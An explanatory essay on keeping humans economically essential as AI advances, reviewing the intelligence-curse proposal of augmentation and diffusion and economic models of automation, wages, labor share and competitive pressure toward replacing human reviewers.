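# Keeping Humans Economically Essential Through Augmentation and Widely Distributed AI

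## The proposal and the claims it depends on

Keeping people economically essential is one proposed response to the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do nearly all paid work. Its advocates want AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and they want capable AI to be widely distributed. People are economically essential when output would fall sharply if they stopped working and nobody could soon make up the loss. This gives them leverage, the influence people have because others would lose something valuable if they stopped cooperating. Advocates are concerned about this leverage as well as income.

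The proposal responds to a worry about incentives. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work gains when they are educated and productive, so it has reason to pay for schools and courts and some reason to listen to complaints. An employer short of skilled staff has reason to pay well and treat people decently. AI that replaces labor weakens these incentives. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from those resources. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he classes it as a tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great harm.

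### An accountant and her software

An accountant who prepares tax returns for small shops might buy a program that reads receipts, sorts the expenses and marks the entries that look odd. She still decides what the odd entries mean and advises the shop owners. This is augmentation, in which a technology raises what a worker can do while the worker still takes part in the task. If the shop owners instead upload their receipts to a service that prepares and files the returns without an accountant, that is automation, in which a technology does a task without the worker who used to do it.

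Augmentation and automation are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Even the accountant's program automates the sorting, and its effect on accountants as a group depends on demand. If each accountant can now serve three times as many shops, and no more shops want the service, two in three accountants lose their work. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gives an example with a better outcome for workers. Jet engines greatly raised each pilot's output, and air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose as well. He grants that most technologies involve both augmentation and automation, and that much depends on how firms deploy them. Economists have since tried to classify technologies by their effect on workers, which is harder than classifying them by whether a worker is present.

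A human in the loop is a person who must direct, check or approve what an AI system does. A law requiring the accountant to sign every tax return before it is filed would put her in the loop even if her checks caught nothing, so being in the loop doesn't prove that production needs the person. Drago and Laine use the phrase more broadly, for an economy in which production still goes through people and they are paid for their part in it.

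Diffusion is the spread of capable AI to many people and organizations on terms they control. Control matters because if the accountant rents her program by the month, the vendor can raise the price, withdraw the product or start selling tax preparation directly to her clients. An open-weight model would leave her less exposed, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) and run it. If she runs it on her own office computer, the vendor cannot take it back.

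### The two stages of the plan

In "Breaking the Intelligence Curse", a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose a remedy with three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting means hardening society against misuse and runaway AI, so that governments have less reason to keep the technology in a few hands. Democratizing means strengthening institutions, for instance through campaign finance reform and faster courts. Diffusion is the economic part of the plan and has two stages.

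In the short term, developers build tools that assist people, and so prolong the period in which people are necessary. Drago and Laine think this period exists because AI still lacks context, judgment in unusual cases and the ability to work unsupervised for long stretches. They propose to take advantage of these gaps by dividing up the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. An agent must hold goals, understand its situation, plan and act, but engineers don't have to build all of these abilities into one system. A product can do some of them and leave the rest to a person. That person then resembles a chief executive, who is useful to the company even if, for every task the executive performs, somebody on the staff is better at it.

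The extra years give voters and legislators time to respond, while full automation within a single election cycle would give them almost none. The extra years also let many firms and individuals, not only a handful of AI companies, accumulate skills, data and property in the new economy. To help them, Drago and Laine recommend cheap open-weight AI, local control of data, and models that small businesses can easily adapt to their own knowledge. Price matters because a system that costs $20,000 a year may be a bargain for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for the employee who would like to use it.

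It is unclear how many years the plan can count on. Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025 that, on the trend measured by the evaluation organization METR, AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. The length of the tasks AI could complete was then doubling about every seven months. They thought it very likely that algorithmic breakthroughs, among other things, would speed this up, so seven years is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Regardless of the trend, they expected vague, context-rich work to resist automation longer than METR's clearly defined tasks.

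Drago and Laine accept that, in the long term, people will be able to compete with AI less often as it improves, and they expect people to move into delegating, owning and deciding what is worth doing. For this stage they want AI aligned to each user, which captures that person's judgment and tastes in detail and acts on their behalf. These agents might also earn their users an income. Drago co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build such models; it has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, according to MATS's short biography, *Luke Drago*. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that a human is always at the top.

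They write that augmentation, the first stage, is not "an infinitely durable fix" and is meant to reach the later period with a working democracy and widely spread ownership. They also expect AI tools to increase the rewards to exceptional talent, but reply that states would still have reason to invest in people if only a small fraction remained economically relevant. This is a much weaker protection than the one they set out to preserve. A state that needs only its most gifted citizens has reason to search for them in every school, but once it has found them, it has little economic reason to heed everyone else.

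### Sixty years of the same idea

The short-term stage divides labor much as Licklider (1960) proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, where people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then found the answer in a few seconds.

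Licklider distinguished this partnership from the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, in which people mainly did what could not feasibly be automated. The distinction still matters because a worker who does only what a machine cannot do keeps the job only until engineers automate that work too. But Licklider also presented the partnership as an interim, and conceded thinking in the "distant future" to machines alone. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking unaided before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership once somebody had built it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

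Two years later Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the idea its modern name and illustrated it with an architect who designs a building at a large screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect chooses the layout and materials. The clerk redraws the hillside after each change and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart treated the person, tools, language, working methods and training as a single system, in which a change to one part may require changes to all the others. On this view, a firm that installs a program on its accountant's computer may also need to change her training and working methods to augment her. Engelbart also wanted computers to be personal tools, at a time when they cost far too much for that.

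While Licklider and Engelbart asked how people could think better, Brynjolfsson asks what happens to people's power when machines imitate them. He notes that most of the knowledge needed for production has historically been in people's heads. Each person can hold only a little of it, and nobody can transfer legal ownership of what another person knows. Economic theory holds that whoever controls an asset essential to a business has bargaining power with that business, so workers' knowledge has given them influence as well as wages. Once the same knowledge is in a machine, someone can own it, copy it and concentrate it. Redistribution could still keep everyone comfortable, but the recipients would be poorly placed to resist if those who control the technology changed the terms. Brynjolfsson calls this condition, in which people without power have no way to improve their position, the Turing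 Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a person.

Brynjolfsson also believes that augmentation creates more value than automation. He asks readers to imagine that Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited pottery and cart repairs, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and some 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The thought experiment shows that copying existing tasks is a poor ambition, but it doesn't follow that people must perform the new ones. An AI able to learn a new occupation as fast as a person could leave the economy inventive and its workers unnecessary. Brynjolfsson himself warns that the past pattern is not guaranteed to continue.

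Brynjolfsson argues that the market may not choose augmentation on its own, even if it is worth more, because several groups have reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like to copy a human ability because they already know the task is possible. Managers find it simpler to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. Legislators in the United States have taxed labor more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

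### What has to be true

The strategy depends on four claims. The first is that people add something to production that AI alone lacks. The second is that, despite competition, society can steer AI development toward tools that use this contribution. The third is that ordinary people can get access to capable AI on terms they control. The fourth is that being economically necessary gives people political influence.

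Controlled experiments give the most direct evidence of what people add if they compare people using software with the software alone. An experiment showing that an accountant works faster with software than without it establishes that the software is useful, but not that the accountant is necessary. Usage records and employment data can show whether firms behave as though people still contribute, and economic models can estimate how large the human share of the work must be to sustain wages. Drago and Laine are not confident that the contribution will last. In their story of an ordinary company in 2030, a year-long trial shows that people in the loop slow the system down and make its results worse.

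Steering means deliberately changing which technologies people develop and adopt, through taxes, subsidies, rules or design choices. Drago and Laine come close to arguing against it themselves, because they predict that competitors will crush any firm that keeps its junior staff after AI becomes cheaper and better, and they apply similar reasoning to countries. Drawing on a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect*, *The Intelligence Curse* describes how scarce bronze weapons let a small chariot-riding elite dominate the battlefield, until cheaper iron armed whole populations and power spread out again. States adopted whatever social order won wars. Drago and Laine draw the hopeful lesson that inventors who change the available technology also change which societies can compete. But they admit that systems which divide the work between people and AI may eventually lose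 to unified agents, in which case steering might only delay that outcome. Theory about competition bears on this claim, as do the fortunes of companies that sold assistance, the effects of laws and contracts that required human workers, and natural experiments with taxes and subsidies.

Whether people can get capable AI on terms they control depends partly on how far models that run on personal hardware trail the best ones and on what they cost, both of which can be measured. It also depends on security evidence, because governments may restrict open-weight models that they consider dangerous. Drago and Laine's precedent is the personal computer, which turned a tool of large bureaucracies into one that individuals and start-ups could use against them. They acknowledge in a footnote that when strong AI becomes cheap, rich firms will be able to buy something stronger. An accountant with last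 year's model can still compete if each increase in intelligence brings smaller returns, but she may not be able to in a winner-take-all field. Drago and Laine know of no general argument that settles which case is more common.

Testing the political claim requires history and comparisons between countries, and the comparison Drago and Laine rely on most gives it mixed support. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per head, each ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended much on his people's work for revenue, so economic need cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to the threats that rulers perceive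 to their own survival, which suggests that people can have leverage for reasons other than their labor.

Some readers objected when Drago and Laine presented *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong. One rejected the standard account of the resource curse and thought Norway and Congo too different to compare. Another argued that economic pressure works slowly, and that AI-enabled coups, propaganda or lobbying would disempower people sooner. Drago and Laine answered that economic pressures can act suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars made states change quickly, and that coups and lobbying become much easier once people no longer have an economic role. If they are right, people's work protects them against a seizure of power as well as against slow neglect. Wage statistics can't test this claim, because it concerns what soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse to do.

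## What economic models say about when people remain necessary

Economic models can show how much output an economy would lose if its workers stopped working, and how that loss changes as machines improve, but they can't predict what soldiers or officials would refuse to do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains a framework that most recent models of AI and work build on.

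### Production as a range of tasks

Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. People can do all of these tasks, and a company can use machines or software for some of them instead. Acemoglu and Restrepo place the tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows along the line. Machines can do the tasks up to a point I, and only people can do the rest. Automation moves I forward. Technologies that create new tasks for people move N forward, which adds tasks at the end of the line and removes the oldest ones from the start.

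Automation affects the demand for labor in two opposite ways. Machines take over tasks that companies used to pay people to do, which is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so companies produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks raise productivity too, and they widen the range of work that people do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

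They calculate the net effect from the fact that total wages equal, by definition, value added multiplied by the labor share, the part of value added that goes to workers. Suppose a shirt company has $100 million in value added and pays 60 percent of it, or $60 million, to its workers. It then automates its cutting room, and the labor share falls to 50 percent. If value added rises to $130 million, total wages rise to $65 million, but if it rises to only $110 million, they fall to $55 million. So the machines that hurt workers most may be mediocre ones, which cost slightly less than the people they replace and add little to output.

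In this model, automation always lowers the labor share of the industry that adopts it. In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution (how easily one input can replace another) equals one, and the labor share is N − I, the fraction of tasks that people do. If N is 1 and automation raises I from 0.4 to 0.5, the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent. New tasks that raise N to 1.1 bring it back to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo believe that wages grew rapidly in the past, with a stable labor share, because new tasks offset those that machines took over. In American industry data, they find that displacement sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly over the three decades before they wrote.

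Wages can rise even as the labor share falls. The average wage is output per hour multiplied by the labor share, so it rises whenever output per hour grows proportionally more than the share shrinks. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. The estimate is fragile because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the result. It also assumes competitive markets, and Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall along with the labor share where the cause is market power. But the general point still holds, as does their warning that when few people own capital, a falling labor share could add to political dangers such as the resource curse.

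### Which technologies favor workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use the same framework to judge technologies by their effect on workers. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five categories of technology. A labor-augmenting technology makes workers faster at what they already do, as when an electrician replaces a hand-operated wire stripper with an electric one. A capital-augmenting technology improves the machine itself, as when the electric stripper becomes lighter and faster. An automating technology, such as a robot that installs cable, does the task without the electrician.

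An expertise-leveling technology lets less specialized workers do what once required specialists. For example, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter. Previously, one person drew the blood, another analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted it. Finally, a new task-creating technology creates demand for expertise that nobody needed before, as fiber-optic cable and ethernet networks did for electricians. Augmentation in the broad sense can belong to any of these categories except automation, so knowing that a tool augments someone isn't enough to tell whether workers gain from it.

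Acemoglu and colleagues use three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much design matters. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through cameras on a hard hat and tells an untrained person with a screwdriver what to do next. There is still a human in the loop, but airlines would have no reason to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge.
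- The AMT Assistant advises a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs and readings and gets back suggested tests and repairs. She can take on rarer and harder faults, but so can less experienced colleagues, who now compete with her.
- AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work so new that almost nobody does it yet.

Only Liftoff, which creates new tasks, counts as unequivocally pro-worker. Expertise pays well when somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job within three days. A tool that makes workers faster can lower the price of their work by more than it raises the quantity. A leveling tool makes expertise less scarce, and automation makes it unnecessary.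 New tasks raise the demand for expertise without taking work from anyone who already does it. Even so, a second version of Liftoff would expose the first spacecraft mechanics to competition, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that a tool like Liftoff may be relatively rare.

New tasks also favor workers partly by definition. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better, but they use the term only for tasks in which people have the advantage. This definition doesn't establish how many such tasks AI will create.

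The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of "pro-worker" contains a paradox. To meet it, a technology must spread capabilities to more workers and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise normally has to be scarce to be valuable. His test case is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage, yet Gans has never heard anyone call it bad for workers.

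The two goals are compatible if demand for workers grows faster than their supply, as it did for airline pilots after the jet engine arrived. But Gans is right that the value of each expert's skill is a poor measure of how workers do as a group. Suppose 100 engine specialists earn $100,000 each, and a leveling tool lets 200 people who earned $40,000 join them, with pay in the occupation settling at $70,000. The specialists lose $3 million in total and the newcomers gain $6 million, so workers as a group gain $3 million even though the expertise is worth less than before. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on American taxi and chauffeur drivers, whose number rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018 while their relative earnings fell. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, but they acknowledge that it created many jobs.

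A worker's individual leverage depends on how scarce their skill is, while a group's leverage depends on how much its work is needed. One engine specialist among 100 can threaten to quit and expect to be taken seriously, but one among 300 probably can't. If planes can't fly without the specialists' work, though, all 300 together can still ground the fleet. Spreading expertise therefore weakens each person's bargaining position but not the group's, provided the group can organize, whereas automation weakens both.

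### How wages and leverage come apart

A small model with two inputs makes it possible to measure need directly. Let output be

Y = [0.5 L^r + 0.5 M^r]^(1/r)

where L is labor and M is the quantity of AI services. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − r). Labor stays at 1 while AI services grow from 1 to 100, and employers pay workers what an additional unit of labor adds to output. At the start, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labor share is 50 percent, whatever the elasticity.

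With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and AI can replace people fairly easily. When AI services reach 100, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or 30.25. The wage rises from 0.5 to 2.75, but the labor share falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If all labor stopped, output would fall by 75 percent at the start (from 1 to 0.25), but by about 17 percent once AI is abundant (from 30.25 to 25).

With an elasticity of 0.5, output falls to zero if people stop working, however plentiful AI becomes. Yet with AI services at 100, the wage reaches only 1.96, because the fixed supply of labor keeps total output just below 2. The table gives the outcomes at that level of AI services, including two further cases.

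| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labor share | Output lost if all labor stops | Output lost if half stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 29% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 17% | 5% |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

Workers can therefore earn good wages without having much leverage. They earn 40 percent more at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5, but if they all stopped working, output would fall by only about a sixth instead of to zero. The labor share is a better guide to leverage than the wage, though it usually understates how much output a complete stoppage would eliminate, because each further reduction in labor lowers output by more than the one before. At an elasticity of 1, for example, workers receive half of output, but nothing would be produced without them.

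Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in general are mostly reassuring. Autor and Kausik cite studies with values from 0.5 to 1.5 and estimate 0.92 for the United States. If AI resembled earlier capital, an economy near that figure could not do without people. But economists derive these estimates from gradual change in economies where people still did much of the work, and AI that keeps learning new tasks could raise the elasticity itself.

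### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens as automation approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the range machines can handle grows steadily. They also give a reason to doubt that new tasks will always provide work for people. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of old operations such as defining a goal, writing a draft, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. On that view, once machines can do all the elementary operations, they can do any new job as soon as it appears.

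Wages in their model first rise and then fall. While people still do many of the tasks, labor is scarce, and automation raises wages by putting plentiful capital to use. Later, but before full automation, displaced workers crowd into the shrinking set of human tasks until a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital. If capital is ten times as plentiful as labor, this happens when machines can do about 91 percent of tasks (ten elevenths). In one illustration, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent.

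When machines do 95 percent of tasks and capital is still ten times as plentiful as labor, the result is almost the reverse of the economy with good wages and little leverage. Wages have already collapsed, but output would fall to zero if everyone stopped working, because the last 5 percent of tasks need people. Yet Korinek and Suh's equations imply that output would fall by only about 4 percent if 45 percent of workers left, since those who stayed could cover the human tasks. Workers would therefore have leverage only if nearly all of them acted together.

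Investment can keep wages up, because more capital makes labor scarce again in the tasks that people still do. Korinek and Suh simulate whether investment keeps pace with automation in four scenarios. If machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse early, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and around year nine enough capital has accumulated for wages to start growing again.

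Much therefore depends on whether human work has such a tail. Korinek and Suh suggest it may not, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, labor eventually loses its scarcity even with a long tail, because investment can't keep up with automation. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but in their 20-year scenario the lost output would eventually approach everything the economy could have produced.

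In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can grow indefinitely only if bottleneck work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Such work may include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computation can replicate any kind of work, and that the supply of computation grows without limit.

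Under these assumptions, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people could supply an essential input, growth in the rest of the economy would raise its price until it became worthwhile to supply it with computation. After that, people and computers add to output separately instead of multiplying each other's contribution, much like the perfect substitutes in the table. A wage cannot exceed the value of the computation that would replace the worker. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes computation worth $40 in other uses, employers will pay her at most $40 an hour. Wages can still rise if automated research makes the whole economy more productive, but they rise more slowly than output, and the labor share tends to zero.

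Restrepo also proves that, if computation and labor are the only scarce inputs, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before. Since they could earn their old wages there, competitive employers elsewhere can't pay less. This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that uses no computation, and in Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages after full automation equal wages with no automation. But their simulations begin with machines already doing 61 percent of tasks, and the starting values imply a fall in the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5. Today's workers also benefit from a large stock of machines, so Restrepo's proof doesn't rule out a fall from current wages. The zone would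 also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if it has to compete for them.

Restrepo raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Fortune (2026) reports this more strongly, as a claim about most human work. This outcome would help employment but weaken workers' leverage, because the surviving jobs would be the ones the economy could most easily do without. Restrepo says the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

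### Work valued because a person does it

Some buyers may want a service because a person provides it. Restrepo doubts that this puts any work permanently beyond machines. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system as good as the world's best therapists were available at any hour, and he treats the human touch as a shortfall that more computation can make up. His argument is persuasive for medical treatment, where the patient mainly wants to recover, but weaker for a funeral or a football match, where much of what people value is that other people take part. If no amount of computation would satisfy these buyers, Restrepo's first assumption fails for such work, and so does his limit on its wages. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only people can provide, labor would keep at least a tenth of national income, and wages would rise with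 output, however cheap computation became.

None of these models estimates how much people would spend on human services as they grew richer. Even strong demand for those services might restore workers' wages without giving them much leverage over a government. If every musician and waiter went on strike, people would lose something they value, but power stations, laboratories and police forces would keep running.

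Judges and lawmakers could do more damage by refusing to work. Korinek and Suh count them, along with priests, among the "nostalgic jobs" that society might reserve for people after machines can do them, and they show that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But a judge in a reserved job has leverage because society chose to reserve it, and society can reverse that choice. Korinek and Suh note that if machines became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it might become hard to defend leaving many judgments to people.

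### How soon people would stop being necessary

These results describe where an economy ends up, and Restrepo's figures suggest that the end could be distant. He puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But AI may do a job with far less computation than a brain uses. The pace also depends on what is scarce. If computation is scarce, companies automate each kind of work gradually, as it becomes worth the cost. If better algorithms are scarce, a skill's wage can drop abruptly when AI learns the last task that depended on it, which would leave workers and legislators little time to respond.

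*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* gives a reason to expect people to stay involved, at least for now. An automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that helps an expert can be useful despite its faults, as a stethoscope is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that productivity gains will take time because firms must first build ways to verify AI's work and fit it into their operations. It attributes this verification bottleneck to the uneven performance of current systems. If so, the human role shrinks as AI becomes more consistent, because people checking its work find fewer errors worth correcting. Verification is also a task like any other in Restrepo's model, so people remain necessary for it only while machines cannot do it at a reasonable cost.

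## What theory says about competition and the pull toward replacement

A firm can use simple arithmetic to decide whether to go on paying a person to check AI's work. Suppose a company prepares tax returns with AI and has an accountant review each one. The review is worth paying for when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the review

Suppose a company pays an accountant $10 to spend ten minutes reviewing each tax return its AI prepares. She catches half of the errors, and each one she misses costs the company $500 in penalties and refunds. If the AI gets 5 percent of returns wrong, the review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $500, or $12.50 per return, and the company keeps it. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, the review saves $2.50 and the company drops it. The break-even error rate is 4 percent. Below that, the review costs more than it saves because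 there are too few errors to catch, even though the accountant is as good at her job as before.

Reviewers stay employed longer when errors are expensive. If a mistake costs $50,000, as it might in a hospital, the same review pays until the AI errs in fewer than one case in 2,500. A company can also review only some cases. Suppose the AI gets 1 percent of tax returns wrong but can flag a tenth of the returns that together contain 80 percent of its errors. Eight percent of the flagged returns are then wrong, so reviewing one of them saves $20. If the company reviews only those, it still needs accountants, but only a tenth as many unless it takes on more clients.

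The delay caused by review also adds to its cost. If customers would pay $3 more to get a return immediately, the cost of review rises to $13, which is more than the $12.50 it saves even at a 5 percent error rate.

A company that gets this calculation wrong in either direction will have higher costs than its competitors. At a 1 percent error rate, a company that keeps its reviewers out of loyalty spends $7.50 more per return than it saves, and a rival can undercut it by that much. At 5 percent, if nobody pays extra for speed, a rival that fires its reviewers has higher costs. But this holds only if companies pay for their own errors. Suppose customers bear $200 of each $500 error and can't tell in advance which companies are careful. At the same 5 percent rate, a review then saves the company only $7.50, less than the $10 it costs, so the company drops it, even though it saves the company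 and its customers $12.50 together. A law that made the company liable for the full $500 would give it a reason to keep the accountant as long as the error rate stayed above 4 percent.

### The case that replacement wins

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people become more of a hindrance as AI improves. A tool AI, such as a navigation app, gives answers that people review and act on, while an agent AI acts for itself. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining step takes up more of the total time, a rule called Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. A firm may therefore remove the person even if the AI alone is worse in some other respect.

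People can also add errors. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, and since then people have mainly prepared openings. The same could happen to the accountant. Suppose the AI gets 5 percent of returns wrong, and she wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct ones. At $500 per mistake, her errors cost the company an average of $4.75 per return. This cuts the value of her review from $12.50 to $7.75, which is less than the company pays for it.

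Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programmers could tell exactly when human help began to make the machine's play worse. Few jobs give such quick and certain feedback, so a firm may keep people for years after they stop helping, or dismiss them too early. Chess shows that a partnership between people and machines can be temporary, but we can't infer from it how long one would last in medicine or law.

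Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools, provided they have enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can choose only to give answers, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. But the same reasoning favors keeping people available, because an AI that can consult a person can also choose not to, and so can do at least as well as one that can't. The proof leaves out costs, so it can't settle whether a firm will pay for the person. Gwern's economic argument does consider costs, but Gwern concedes that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there".

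In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the competitive argument to management as well as routine work. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that companies with strict human oversight become uncompetitive. They also argue that investors will prefer businesses that can expand by using AI, because a human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Human labor is also subject to minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent burdens. The low cost of copying is a lasting feature of software, but legislators could change the difference in regulation and tax.

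Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legislators would. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback that speeds the process up. People who see their influence shrinking may organize, strike or vote for restrictions, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He is right that the scenario needs to explain why opposition fails. Lobbying is part of the explanation, but its success depends on how early people react, since they have more to bargain with while firms still need them.

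### Whether the path of technology is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that the choice between agents and assistive tools is a false one. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined which technologies people will develop and roughly in what order. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminum. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

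Such cases are good evidence that one company can't prevent an invention by refusing to make it, but weaker evidence about what societies do with inventions. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize founders, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but built no carts. He rejects the usual explanation, a lack of draft animals, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The difference between having an invention and using it matters for jobs, because an agent that can do an accountant's work doesn't take any from her until her clients or her employer adopt it.

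Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have restrained some technologies, but argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job about as well at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Printing and encryption also escaped control. Human cloning hasn't yet been a real test because its advantages would take decades to appear.

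Drago calls this rule unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that any technology people gave up must not have been decisive. That charge is too strong, since an observer can check beforehand whether a good substitute is available. But the rule doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, because when applied to AI it makes the outcome depend on how much better full automation is than people working with AI. If an accountant with good software prepares returns about as well and as cheaply as an AI agent, legislators could restrict the agent as they restricted nuclear power. If the agent costs a tenth as much, they probably couldn't restrict it for long.

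Barnett and colleagues cite cleaning as evidence that the gap will be large. A worker with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. The example shows that automation removes a limit on scale, but it leaves out what the robots cost, and removing the limit makes no difference where robots cost more than cleaners.

Drago uses renewable energy as his model for steering. Solar power was once too expensive to compete, but governments and investors supported it, and it became cheaper as manufacturers produced more. He expects assistive AI to benefit from a similar learning curve. It has more potential customers than enterprise automation, so its developers get feedback sooner, and people threatened with replacement will pay for tools that keep them employed.

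The comparison with solar panels is weak in one respect, because more production made the whole panel cheaper but may lower only the cost of an augmented worker's software, not the cost of her time. Developers of agents can also use most of the same improvements in the underlying models. Drago recognizes that once enough people have lost their jobs, they can no longer afford the tools, so he thinks the effort has to start before automation has gone far.

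The two sides disagree less about the near future than their titles suggest. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will augment people in the short run because its abilities are limited, and that governments may be able to delay or regulate its use. The first stage of Drago and Laine's plan depends only on these two points. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they think it would do harm, above all by postponing medical cures. This is an argument about what people should choose, and it would be unnecessary if they had no choice.

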